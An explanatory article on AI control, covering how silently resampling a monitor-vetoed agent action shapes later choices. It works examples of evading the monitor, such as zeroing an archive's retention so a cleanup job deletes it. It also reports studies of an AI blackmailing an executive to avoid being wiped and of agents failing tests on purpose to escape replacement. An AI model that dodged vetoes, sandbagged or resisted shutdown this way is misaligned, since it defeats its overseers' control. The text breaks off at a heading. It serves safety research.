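# How resampling a blocked action affects an AI agent's later reasoning and goals

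## What happens when an agent's action is vetoed and the model tries again?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and sometimes move money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so operators often put a monitor between the model and its tools. The monitor, which may be a fixed rule, a second model or a person, checks each action the agent proposes and either allows or vetoes it. One simple response to a veto is resampling, which means discarding the proposed action and having the same model produce another.

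When an action is vetoed, the system can report the denial in the text the model reads, usually as the result of the attempted call. It can also resample silently, so that the model continues from a record that omits the rejected proposal. Researchers in AI control, a field that looks for ways to get useful work from models that might be working against their operators, have studied resampling as a safeguard, but it is less clear what the agent does next. It may go along with the purpose of the veto, reach the forbidden result by another route, or simply continue the user's task by permitted means.

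### How an agent takes a turn

The model takes in text and puts out text, and ordinary software, called the host, does everything else. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *From Denial to Detour*. The host passes the model a running text of everything said and done so far, and the model answers with a tool call. The host then adds the result to the text and asks the model for its next move. This running text is the model's context, and it holds the instructions, the user's request, the agent's earlier turns and every tool result. An event that leaves no text in the context cannot affect the model's next output.

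Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this version of the loop, known as ReAct, in symbols. At step *t*, the agent has a history *H*. It writes a plan *p* in words, then picks an action *a* (a tool and its arguments) based on both the plan and the history. The tool returns an observation *o*, the host adds the triple (*p*, *a*, *o*) to *H*, and step *t* + 1 begins. The order matters here because by the time the model names an action, its own argument for that action is already in the context.

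The model can still reply in different ways. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An early draw affects everything after it, so the same context can lead to quite different plans. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) reran two of their agents, and all 600 step histories matched the originals exactly. But when they sampled many final reports from the same state, they found 87 episodes with at least one honest report and at least one false one.

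Resampling after a veto can produce a different action even if nothing in the model has changed. It can also produce the same action again, and is more likely to if the model originally gave that action a high probability.

### Four ways to overrule a proposal

"Resampling" covers designs that differ in what they keep.

The lightest form of resampling keeps the agent's reasoning and redraws only the action. If the reasoning ends in favor of deleting the largest folder, the model chooses the new action with that reasoning still in its context. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a 2026 paper, gives an idea of how strongly existing reasoning affects the choice. The experiment joined the prompt from one decision to the opening stretch of reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action, then forced a choice. Over 396 of these pairs, the model gave an average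 probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. This held even with just the first tenth of the reasoning. A model's own reasoning about the case at hand would presumably have at least as strong an effect.

A more thorough design resamples the whole turn, including the reasoning. The model starts again from the last tool result and may arrive at a different plan. But earlier turns stay in the context, so if the agent remarked three turns ago that a certain folder was the obvious thing to delete, that remark still influences the new plan.

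Unlike the first two designs, which can hide the veto from the agent, the third tells the agent that its action was blocked. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests this design on agents that operate a desktop computer. Its tasks pair a harmless instruction with a hazard planted in the state of the machine. In one task, the user wants the YouTube history cleared, but the browser history also holds entries from other sites, which a careless agent would delete too. A guardrail model receives the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the action is blocked, it doesn't run, and the agent gets a short explanation from the guardrail and proposes a revised action from the same state. The agent gets two retries. If the guardrail rejects the second retry too, the run ends and counts as a failure.

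The guardrail made little difference. Without it, the agent finished 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and two runs hit the retry limit. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had been safe without it. It was poor at recognising unsafe actions in these tasks, so it probably gave the agent few chances to revise, and the results are weak evidence of how well agents do so.

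Designers also choose how long an agent can see that its action was denied. Sun and colleagues built a guardrail with three verdicts: proceed, refuse and update. When the verdict is "update", the rejected plan and the guardrail's feedback go into a temporary context, and the agent revises its plan, up to a set number of attempts. Once a revision passes, the algorithm adds only the accepted plan, the action and its result to the lasting history. The agent therefore knows about the veto while it revises, but by the next step the only record of it is whatever the revised plan mentions.

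In the fourth design, substitution, the system runs a different action, chosen by another model, a rule or a person, and records it as the agent's own. On its next turn, the agent reads an action it didn't choose. *History Anchors* (2026) describes a similar situation in production systems, where a planner, a tool-using model and a verifier may all read one growing log of earlier actions, regardless of who took them.

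### An agent that needs disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes on a nearly full server. The agent lists the largest folders, finds a 300-gigabyte archive that several teams share, and proposes to delete it, but the monitor vetoes the command.

The monitor's owner wants to prevent the loss of the archive, and the command was just one way to cause it. Lian and colleagues distinguish an effect, the change in the world that a policy governs, from a path, a tool call that produces it. They point out that people state policies in terms of effects while permission checks apply to paths, and one effect usually has several paths. For example, moving, copying and rewriting a file can all put it in the same folder.

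For example, the agent might adapt coherently by clearing 80 gigabytes of its own temporary files, then stopping and telling the user that most of the remaining space is in a shared archive, which it has left alone, and that the teams who own the archive should decide. One would hope for this response after a visible denial. After a silent denial, the agent would have to reach the same decision on its own, because nothing in its context marks the archive as off limits.

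The agent might instead find a workaround. For example, it could change the archive's retention period to zero days. The server's routine clean-up job would then delete every file that night, without a second deletion command reaching the monitor.

Or the agent might pursue the user's goal by permitted means. It compresses old logs, removes unused software images, reaches 200 gigabytes and reports that it has finished, without mentioning the archive again.

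The workaround and the permitted route look similar because in both, the agent loses its first option, keeps its goal and finds another way to reach it. The goal of freeing disk space is still legitimate after the veto, so persistence alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The difference is whether the archive survives. Some cases are harder to judge. If the agent moves the archive to slower storage in another building, that's fine if the veto was meant to preserve the data, but it defeats the veto if the concern was that people open those files every day. An agent can at least try to work out which reason applies if it was given an explanation, but it has no reason to try if it doesn't know there was a veto.

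The second ambiguity is more awkward. The transcript can't show whether the agent that compressed the logs settled on a plan that leaves shared data alone, or just happened to sample a different plan this time and would have gone back to the archive if the logs had been 50 gigabytes smaller.

An agent's intent has to be inferred from many samples. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single run is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, because the model defines a distribution of possible runs. In the main experiments, the researchers cut a chain of reasoning at each sentence and generated 100 continuations from each cut. Reading the agent's stated reasons can't replace this sampling. In scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, the researchers found that sentences about the model's own survival had almost no influence on whether the blackmail went ahead.

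"Intent" here therefore means the goal or plan that best predicts the agent's choices across many samples, with no claim about what, if anything, the agent experiences. To apply it to the server, run the agent a hundred times from the moment after the veto. If 60 of those runs go after the archive by some other route, then "get rid of the archive" predicts its behaviour well, however innocent any one run looks. If three do, the first proposal was probably a bad draw. It also helps to vary the situation, for instance by leaving 200 gigabytes of obvious rubbish on the disk, and to see whether the archive is still a target. (The numbers are invented; the procedure is what counts.)

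### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would have a monitor veto an action, then follow the agent to the end of the task in two groups of runs. In one group, the model would sample another action with no record of the veto. In the other, the agent would learn of the veto. No published study appears to have done this, but several come close in different ways.

The closest study to plain resampling is by Fayyazi and colleagues. They read an agent's internal activations just before it writes a tool call, and when those activations indicate an unauthorised action, the system discards the turn and generates it again without telling the agent. Unlike plain resampling, the system steers the model during the second attempt, adding a fixed vector to its activations to push it away from the violation. With one model, Gemma-4, a single intervention cut violations on that turn from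 41% to 5.5%. But when the researchers followed those runs for six more turns, 70% of the prevented violations had happened after all. The share was 59 to 65% for two other models and 16% for a fourth. The researchers write that "the intent outlives a steered turn", because the next turn is generated from a context that still supports the violation. A plain silent veto also leaves the earlier context in place, so prevented violations should recur there too, though the rate may well differ.

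*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) includes a retry with no memory of the first attempt, which closely resembles silent resampling in structure. The task was to pick a suitable tool from a list that included distractors. One memoryless retry raised the estimated upper bound on success from 0.50 to 0.57, and a retry with the first tool removed from the list raised it to 0.63. Two retries that could draw on the earlier result gave 0.70, though the extra attempt makes that figure hard to compare with the others. In *Describe-Then-Act* (2026), the agent draws five candidate plans for physical actions, a filter screens them all, and the agent runs one that passes. If none passes, the agent runs one of the rejected plans anyway, so the filter can't reliably block them.

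Other studies let the agent see that something failed but not why. Lian and colleagues gave nine models a failure with no stated reason, and each model switched to another tool at a rate within nine percentage points of its rate after a technical fault. Models seem to treat an unexplained obstacle as something to work around by default. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a small model tried each forbidden action about 1.9 times on average when denials came without feedback, and 1.4 times when they came with it. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents ran under enforced system restrictions, and runs that hit the block on outgoing network traffic averaged 10.5 denials each.

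The word "silent" is likely to cause confusion because *PlanBench-XL* (2026) uses it for tool failures, in tests that replace a needed tool with a substitute. These silent failures cause especially large drops in performance. In those tests the agent's call runs and the problem is in what it returns, whereas a silent veto stops the call from running.

| Work | What happens | How it differs from a silent veto |
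|---|---|---|
| Fayyazi and colleagues | The system regenerates a flagged turn without telling the agent | Steering alters the model while it writes the new turn |
| *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* | The model retries with no memory of its first choice | The first choice was a poor tool, and no monitor forbade it |
| *Describe-Then-Act* | A filter picks among five candidate plans | The study covers the choice of action and not the reasoning that follows |
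| Macar and colleagues | Researchers resample sentences of reasoning | No monitor vetoes an action |
| Lian and colleagues | A call fails with no reason given | The agent sees the failure |
| *LEANGUARD* | A guardrail denies a call, with or without feedback | The agent sees the denial |
| *Permission Denied* | The system refuses an operation while the agent works | The agent meets the refusal directly |
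| *PlanBench-XL* | A substitute tool stands in for a blocked one | The call runs, and its output can mislead later steps |
| *History Anchors* | The log already holds an unsafe action | The earlier action went ahead, and another system may have taken it |

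## What does resampling do to the choice of action, once and over a whole task?

Silent resampling is a form of rejection sampling, in which you draw from a distribution, discard any draw that fails a test, and repeat until one passes. Here the test is a monitor. Probability theory gives the exact effect of this procedure on a single action. The effect over a long task is harder to work out, and the best evidence on it comes from software that rejects single tokens.

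### One veto

Suppose that at one step the server agent would delete the shared archive with probability 0.50, compress old logs with probability 0.35, ask the user with probability 0.10, and set the archive's retention period to zero days with probability 0.05. The monitor blocks only the deletion command.

Write P(a) for the probability that the model proposes action *a*, and Z for the total probability of the allowed actions, here 0.50. The agent can end up with an allowed action *a* on the first draw, with probability P(a). It can also get there on the second draw, after one veto, with probability (1 − Z) × P(a), or on the third, with probability (1 − Z)² × P(a), and so on. The series adds up to

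Q(a) = P(a) / Z

for every allowed action, and zero for the rest. This is the conditional distribution, meaning the model's own probabilities restricted to the allowed actions and rescaled to sum to one. In the example every allowed action doubles: compressing logs goes to 0.70, asking the user to 0.20 and the retention trick to 0.10.

A silent veto doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed actions. Compressing logs was seven times as likely as the retention trick before the veto, and it still is afterwards. The veto therefore doesn't favour workarounds over other allowed actions, but it does make them more common in absolute terms, because resampling spreads the deletion's probability across the remaining actions. If the trick had started at 0.35 and the logs at 0.05, the same veto would have produced the trick 70% of the time.

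The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is here the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. Q/P equals 1/Z for every action that can still occur, so the divergence is −ln Z. That is 0.69 in the example, 0.01 if the monitor blocks 1% of the probability, and 4.6 if it blocks 99%. By this measure, silent resampling enforces a veto with the smallest possible change to the original distribution. For any distribution R that avoids the blocked actions, the divergence from P equals the divergence of R from Q, which is never negative, plus −ln Z. The divergence does not measure whether the monitor blocked the right actions.

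The average number of draws is 1/Z, which can be very large. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to write test files for a database engine under a strict grammar, and 2 of 500 attempts passed. At that rate, each valid file takes about 250 attempts. An operator would set the retry limit well below that, and would then have to decide what happens when the agent reaches it.

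### When a plan lies behind the action

Actions usually come out of plans, and the monitor may see only the action. Suppose the agent settles on a careful plan with probability 0.8 and on a shortcut with probability 0.2. The monitor blocks 5% of the actions that the careful plan produces, by mistake, and 90% of those that the shortcut produces. After each veto the system discards the whole turn, including the reasoning, and the model starts over. (These numbers are invented too.)

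| Plan | Chance that a draw follows it | Chance that the monitor passes its action | Chance of both | Share of accepted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 97.4% |
| Shortcut | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.6% |

The chance that a draw passes is Z = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78, so by Bayes' rule applied to the monitor's pass rates, the shortcut's share of accepted actions is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. That is down from 20%, but the model still has a 20% chance of choosing the shortcut on every fresh draw.

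If the system had halted the agent at the first veto, 2% of turns would have ended in an accepted shortcut action, 76% in an accepted careful one, and 22% in a halt. Resampling replaces the halts with actions, a few of which are accepted shortcuts, so the share of turns ending in an accepted shortcut rises by 0.6 percentage points.

The monitor blocks 22% of draws, 18 points from the shortcut and 4 from the careful plan, so 82% of blocked draws came from the shortcut. The agent never gets this information, but an operator who logs the vetoes can act on it. If the operator keeps only the surviving turns, the transcript will look almost entirely careful.

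If the system keeps the reasoning and redraws only the action, and the reasoning has already committed to the shortcut, every replacement is also the shortcut. Redrawing then only selects for shortcut actions that the monitor misses. The monitor misses one in ten, so getting one through takes ten draws on average. If the system redraws until an action passes, the shortcut's share across all turns is back at 20%, nearly eight times what it was with whole turns redrawn. Limiting retries helps a lot. With three draws, a committed turn gets an action past the monitor 27% of the time, which comes to about 5% of all turns.

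Total commitment is an extreme case. In the belief-action experiment, the borrowed reasoning strongly influenced the action but did not fully determine it, so results for a real agent would probably fall between those of the two calculations. Still, a designer who resamples only the action, perhaps to save computing time, may lose most of the benefit.

### What a silent veto leaves behind

Because the model's next output depends only on its context, a surviving turn carries no sign of the vetoes before it. Imagine two runs whose contexts match word for word. In one, the latest turn was the model's first draw, and in the other it was the fourth, after three vetoes. The model then has exactly the same probabilities for what comes next:

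P(next turn | context, earlier vetoes) = P(next turn | context)

So vetoes affect later behaviour only by selection. They decide which turns get into the context, and they leave no other trace.

So the agent can't learn from a silent veto. If the disk is still nearly full on the next turn and the archive is still the largest folder, the agent may propose the deletion again. It is exactly as likely to do so as if the run had reached the same point without a monitor. That chance may well have fallen, because the accepted turn freed some space or added a different line of thought to the context. But suppose it stays at 0.50 and the monitor misses 2% of deletion commands. The deletion then makes up 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, of accepted actions on each turn, and over 20 turns the archive has about a one-in-three chance of being deleted. An agent that knew about the first veto might have stopped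 trying. In the study by Fayyazi and colleagues, violations returned after steering, which is consistent with an agent not learning from silent vetoes.

By the same argument, a workaround that follows a silent veto can't be a reaction to the veto, because nothing in the model's context shows that the veto happened. The model would sometimes have done the same thing in that situation anyway, and the veto makes it more frequent.

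All this rests on a few assumptions that real systems can break:

- The system has to throw away everything the rejected draw produced, including notes in a memory file and the stored internal computations that serving software keeps to avoid reading the same text twice.
- Each redraw has to use fresh randomness, since a fixed random seed would reproduce the blocked action exactly.
- The blocked command must not have run in part, and the agent must not be able to read the monitor's log.
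- The agent must not see the delay. If tool results carry timestamps, a dozen redraws may appear as an odd gap, and a counter of remaining budget may drop further than the visible text explains.

Even when all of these conditions hold, a model might find its last turn out of character and guess that something intervened. It would be just as likely to guess this if the same turn had come up by chance, without a veto. Vetoes could also shape a model through training on the surviving transcripts, and nothing here rules that out.

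### Step by step, or the task as a whole?

Most monitors allow or block each step as it comes. Resampling each blocked step gives different results from discarding every run that contains a forbidden step and starting the task again, and the difference can be enormous.

Researchers have worked this out for constrained decoding, which engineers use to make models produce valid JSON, database queries or program code. Before each token is chosen, the software sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a valid output to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest. Each masked step is like blocking a small action and resampling without telling the model. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park and colleagues showed that repeated masking does not reproduce the model's own distribution over valid outputs.

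A toy problem from that line of work shows why. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar allows 00000 and every string that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Rejection sampling on whole strings gives each of them probability 1/17. With masking, both digits are legal at the first step, so half of all runs begin with 0. The mask then permits only zeros in those runs, so 00000 comes out half the time.

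The missing ingredient is a look ahead. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write *h*(y) for the survival probability of a partial output *y*, meaning the chance that the model, left to itself, would finish it validly. The exact conditional probability of the next token *v* is then

P(v | y, valid) = P(v | y) × h(yv) / h(y)

Probability theorists call this a Doob h-transform. In the five-digit example, a first 0 survives with probability 1/16, a first 1 always survives, and the empty prefix survives with probability 17/32. The formula therefore gives the correct probability of a first 0, ½ × (1/16) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17. Masking replaces *h*, the survival probability, with a yes-or-no test of whether the prefix can be completed at all.

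Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and exact conditioning agree at a given step only when every allowed token has the same survival probability. When they differ, the KL divergence between them at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest survival probabilities. So masking distorts the choice little when the allowed tokens have similar survival probabilities, but can distort it a lot when some of them have almost no chance of survival.

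The same problem can arise for an agent. Suppose it has two plans for the server, each with probability one half. Plan A starts with harmless steps, such as listing the archive's owners and pausing its backups, but ends in deleting the archive. Plan B compresses logs and is never blocked. At the last step of plan A, the model puts 99% of its probability on the deletion, 0.8% on setting the retention period to zero, and 0.2% on stopping to ask. The monitor blocks only the deletion.

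When the system vetoes actions step by step, half of the runs reach the last step of plan A, because nothing before it was objectionable. At that step, the veto removes 99% of the probability, and rescaling the remainder raises the retention trick from 0.8% to 80%. As a result, 40% of all runs end in the trick. If the system discarded whole runs instead, only one in a hundred plan A runs would survive, and the trick would appear in 0.8% of the accepted runs. The trick is therefore about fifty times as common with step-by-step vetoes, even though the model and the rule are the same.

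This is compatible with the earlier result that a veto preserves ratios, because the veto preserves them only among the actions available at that point, after earlier steps have narrowed the choice.

### Language models caught in the trap

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example with real probabilities. A code model has to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It gives a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, an old name that no longer exists, 19.21% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask allows `matrix` because several valid names begin that way. Once the model has written `matrix_`, it puts 99.59% of its probability on `rank`, which the mask blocks. The model has to choose from the remaining continuations, and it ends up writing `matrix_power` 57.70%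 of the time.

Samples taken under step-by-step vetoes can suggest an intent that the model doesn't have, such as an intent to compute a matrix power. Similarly, when an agent chooses a strange action after a veto late in a plan, that action may not reflect the agent's intent.

In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write short texts without a given vowel, and enforced the ban by masking. The results look even more like evasion. Told to explain how to tie a necktie without the letter "i", the model wrote of a "necktube" and measured it in "unches". Elsewhere it dropped letters from the middle of words, or used Cyrillic characters that look like the banned Latin ones. Human raters scored how well each text respected the intent of the ban, from 1 to 3. Masked outputs averaged 2.32, while outputs from a method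 that could back up and rephrase averaged 2.84 with the same model and prompts.

The lookalike letters are a workaround, since they get past the check and defeat its purpose. But the masking itself caused most of them by letting the model start a word and then blocking its natural ending. This differs slightly from a silent veto, because the prompt stated the ban. The model still started words it wasn't allowed to finish, and an agent that hasn't been told the rule has even less chance of avoiding the problem early on.

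### How far back to go

Melcer and colleagues point out that several decoding methods are the same algorithm, differing only in how much they erase after an error. Plain masking erases only the offending token. An algorithm from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* goes back to the beginning and records which outputs failed so that it won't draw them again. Melcer and colleagues' own method usually goes back to a recent point where the model was unsure. For agents, the equivalent choice is whether to redraw the action, the turn or the whole task.

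Restarting from the beginning after each veto gives the right distribution but is often too slow to be practical. If each of *d* steps has a chance *p* of a veto, an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − p)^d. With a 5% chance of a veto at each of 50 steps, an agent would need 13 attempts on average. In the vowel experiment, the algorithm that restarted from the beginning used an average of 321 model calls for each token it delivered, and it often ran out of budget after a word or two. The method of Melcer and colleagues used 4.2 calls per token, and its texts scored 4.52 out of 5 for quality, against 3.56 for plain masking and 4.68 for the unconstrained model.

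AdapTrack also backs up, with odds chosen to undo the distortion. When `matrix_rank` turns out to be invalid, AdapTrack recomputes how likely the opening `matrix` should have been, and the probability falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of about 0.9% and otherwise goes back and picks another opening.

Li and colleagues tested this on 419 function names that had moved between two versions of the TensorFlow library. For the newer version, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B produced the right name on its first try 6% of the time with no constraint, 11% with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. The gains were smaller on 1,000 real files from GitHub, where StarCoder2, for example, improved from 30% to 41%. On general programming tests, AdapTrack raised first-try success by at most 8% in relative terms. It needed about 60% more model calls in the harder TensorFlow setting. Backing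 up by no more than eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead use a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, which reaches the right distribution through a series of small revisions. The sampler starts with a masked output, cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest under the mask. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, based on how probable each is under the model, with a correction for how easily masking produces them. After ten rounds, the KL divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with masking alone, depending on how the sampler chose the cut. The researchers also used the outputs as starting points for automated bug-hunting in the SQLite database engine. The tests reached 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% when the starting points came from plain masking.

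In August 2026 Özgü and colleagues published a correction that never backs up. They let the model write 1,000 outputs per grammar with no constraint and recorded which ones were valid. A small predictor then learned to estimate, from the state of the parser and the candidate token, how likely a valid ending was. That estimate replaces *h* in the formula above. On 14 small grammars, the correction reduced the KL divergence to between a fifth and a quarter of the masking figure on average. The simpler of two full versions took 2.5 seconds per output, slightly less than masking, while the back-to-the-start algorithm took 16.6. On one database query that joined two tables, however, plain masking stayed closer to the target.

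An operator with logs of past tasks could train a predictor of which early steps tend to lead to a veto, then make the agent less likely to take those steps in the first place. This may be the most practical option for agents because it doesn't require undoing steps already taken. Nobody appears to have tested it on agents with silent vetoes.

### Do output constraints make models reason worse?

Besides distorting which output the model produces, hidden interference might make it reason less well. This concern dates from 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that models scored lower on reasoning tasks if they had to answer in a structured format. Three papers from 2026 disagree about the cause of the lower scores.

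*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of instructing a model to use a format separately from the effect of the mask that enforces it. Across six models with public weights, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, only three showed the loss under masking alone. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could reason freely before formatting its answer. Three more recent commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format, and sometimes gained, but the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, collapsed under masks for formats other than JSON.

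*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports much heavier losses in very small models. In a calendar task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn a request into a tool call. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 91.5% of its calls were correct, compared with 48.0% under a hard mask. Every call was valid JSON in both conditions, so a format check would not have caught the errors. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid booking for 180 minutes.

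A drop that large is hard to explain by masking alone. If the model's JSON was already valid every time, a mask that removes only invalid tokens had almost nothing to remove. Something else probably differed, such as the wording of the prompt or the spacing and field order that the decoder required. Oddly, 102 of the 104 failures under the mask got only the duration wrong. Ray found one small model in the wider test suite that did better with the mask than without it.

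In an October 2026 reply, *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of the right answer if the mask permits that answer and the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay fixed. At each step, masking divides the probability of the right token by a number no greater than one, so the probability of the whole answer can only rise or stay the same. In tests on eleven models, masked answers matched or beat unmasked ones under equal conditions. Constraining the reasoning itself gave mixed results. Forcing models to open with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but one model lost 6.6% on competition mathematics.

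The matrix example is consistent with the proof because masking did no harm by the proof's standard: it raised the probability of the correct `linalg.matrix_rank` from 19.21% to 20.12%. But removing `matrix_rank` and rescaling the other probabilities would have raised it to at least 45%. Masking instead moved nearly all of the freed probability to a wrong answer.

The debate is mildly reassuring about silent vetoes. A silent veto adds no instruction to the context, so it avoids what Lee and colleagues identify as the larger problem. When the system redraws a whole turn, the reasoning that survives is text the model wrote freely. The condition in the proof matters, however, because a monitor may block the action that would have completed the task, and rescaling cannot restore that action.

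### Where tokens and actions differ

After reading the result of each step, an agent that has listed the archive's owners and paused its backups can still drop the plan, restart the backups and turn to the logs. It doesn't have this freedom partway through a function name, which it has to complete from what it has already written.

Replanning changes the numbers in the two-plan example by adding a harmless alternative. Suppose that at the last step the model assigns 90% probability to the deletion, 8% to leaving the archive alone and looking elsewhere, and 2% to the retention trick. After the veto, the agent looks elsewhere 80% of the time and uses the trick 20% of the time. The token experiments therefore probably overstate how often a capable agent would get stuck, although a silent veto gives the agent no particular reason to replan.

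Resampling an agent's actions also has problems that constraining tokens with a grammar does not. Software can discard a token without side effects, but it can't unsend an email, and blocking the last step of a plan may leave earlier steps in effect, such as paused backups. Restarting the whole task is possible only in a sandbox or on a system that can restore its earlier state. A grammar also always gives the same result for the same input, while a monitor can make mistakes, and each redraw is another chance for one.

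An agent can usually achieve the same effect in several ways, so after a deletion is blocked, the most likely allowed action may be the same deletion through another tool. How much of the remaining probability goes to such substitutes depends on how strongly the agent's earlier reasoning commits it to the plan. The calculations in this section take the model's probabilities as given.

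## Does the plan survive when the step that expressed it is removed?

A silent veto removes one command from the record but may leave the plan behind it intact. Researchers can test for this by cutting a sentence from a model's written reasoning, letting the model continue from that point, and checking whether the idea comes back and whether the ending changes.

Macar and colleagues did this in October 2025 with sentences of reasoning. Tests on agents' actions followed in 2026, and they are rougher.

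### The blackmail scenario

The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a consulting firm's email. Some emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at five o'clock and install a different system. Others reveal that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Alex has a few minutes and an email tool, and has been told to answer whatever needs answering. In some runs, it threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

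The researchers collected 20 blackmail runs from each of four models with public weights: two Qwen models, a Llama model adapted by Nvidia, and DeepSeek-R1. For each sentence, another model sorted the endings of the 100 continuations into six types, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

Their simplest measure, counterfactual importance, compares two sets of endings. In one set the sentence *S* stays. In the other, the model has written something with a different meaning in its place:

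importance(S) = KL(endings when the replacement differs from S ‖ endings when S is present)

KL is the divergence described in the previous section. A program scores how similar two sentences are, and they count as different if their score is below the median.

A sentence deleted at line 10 can reappear at line 14. The measure then compares a run that has the plan early with one that has it slightly later, and shows little difference. In the blackmail runs, every category of sentence scored roughly the same on importance.

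So the researchers counted how many times the idea came back after they removed the sentence, a count called the sentence's resilience. They resampled from the point where the sentence had stood and looked for its closest match in the new text. If the match was close enough, they cut the text there and resampled again, stopping when no close match appeared or they reached a limit. They then repeated the importance comparison using only continuations in which nothing similar to the sentence appeared anywhere later.

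This procedure resembles a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and blocks the same idea every time it appears, which is a much stronger intervention than checking only the agent's actions.

### A stated motive that changes little

Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models. They disappeared after about one to four rounds. If the chance of a statement returning were the same in every round, an average of one return would imply a 50% chance each time, and an average of four would imply 80%, so a single redraw would often have failed to remove it.

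Permanently removing the survival statements barely changed the endings. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were only two possible endings and they started out equally likely. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, were harder to remove, and removing them changed the endings more.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the agent's statements about survival are closer to a rationalisation, meaning a reason that accompanies a decision without producing it. If these statements drove the decision, runs without them should contain noticeably less blackmail, but they don't. Adding survival statements to the reasoning also made almost no difference.

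This inference has a gap, though. After the researchers delete the sentence about survival, the emails announcing the wipe are still in the context, and the model can respond to them without ever writing such a sentence. The experiment is good evidence that the sentence has little effect on the model's behavior. Testing whether the prospect of being wiped affects that behavior would require changing what the emails say about the wipe.

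Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tested 15 models in scenarios where an agent has to take a step that leads to its own removal, such as reporting a fault in its own work. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's data, the share of episodes in which agents tried to preserve themselves and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%. The share in which they tried to preserve themselves and cited the task stayed at 12%. In another comparison, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

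So the stated reasons did track something about the behaviour. The two results are compatible, because a threat in the prompt can influence a model even when the model's sentence mentioning it is redundant. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't treat it as settling whether current models preserve themselves. They also tested only four open models, with one rather contrived inbox. Still, an operator who resamples until the agent stops giving a bad reason shouldn't expect much change in what it does.

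### Steps that come back nearly the same

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, applied counterfactual importance to mathematics. The researchers took ten hard problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

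In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first points to 20, since there are five digits and each takes up to four bits. Sentence 13 introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. The model's chance of reaching that answer falls for several sentences before this point, then rises sharply at sentence 13. The later calculations are also necessary, but most of them follow from that plan.

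When the researchers resampled a calculation, the model often wrote nearly the same calculation again. They call this overdetermination, meaning that the earlier text leaves little room for the step to differ. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt changed more often when resampled.

A deletion command is more like the calculation, because reasoning that ends with a decision to delete the archive largely determines the command. Macar and colleagues found a similar case in a test where a model screened job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" went with a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was minuscule because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Vetoing the command is still useful because it saves the archive for the moment, but it may not do much to change what the agent tries next.

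Plans were easy to vary in mathematics and hard to remove in the blackmail runs, partly because the two papers measured different things. Bogdan and colleagues looked at the replacement sentence, while resilience takes in everything that follows. A model can write something else and return to its plan three sentences later. The tasks probably matter too, since a mathematics problem often allows several methods, whereas Alex's inbox contains one obvious piece of leverage. A server with one enormous folder is more like the inbox.

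### Replacing a thought with one the model might have had

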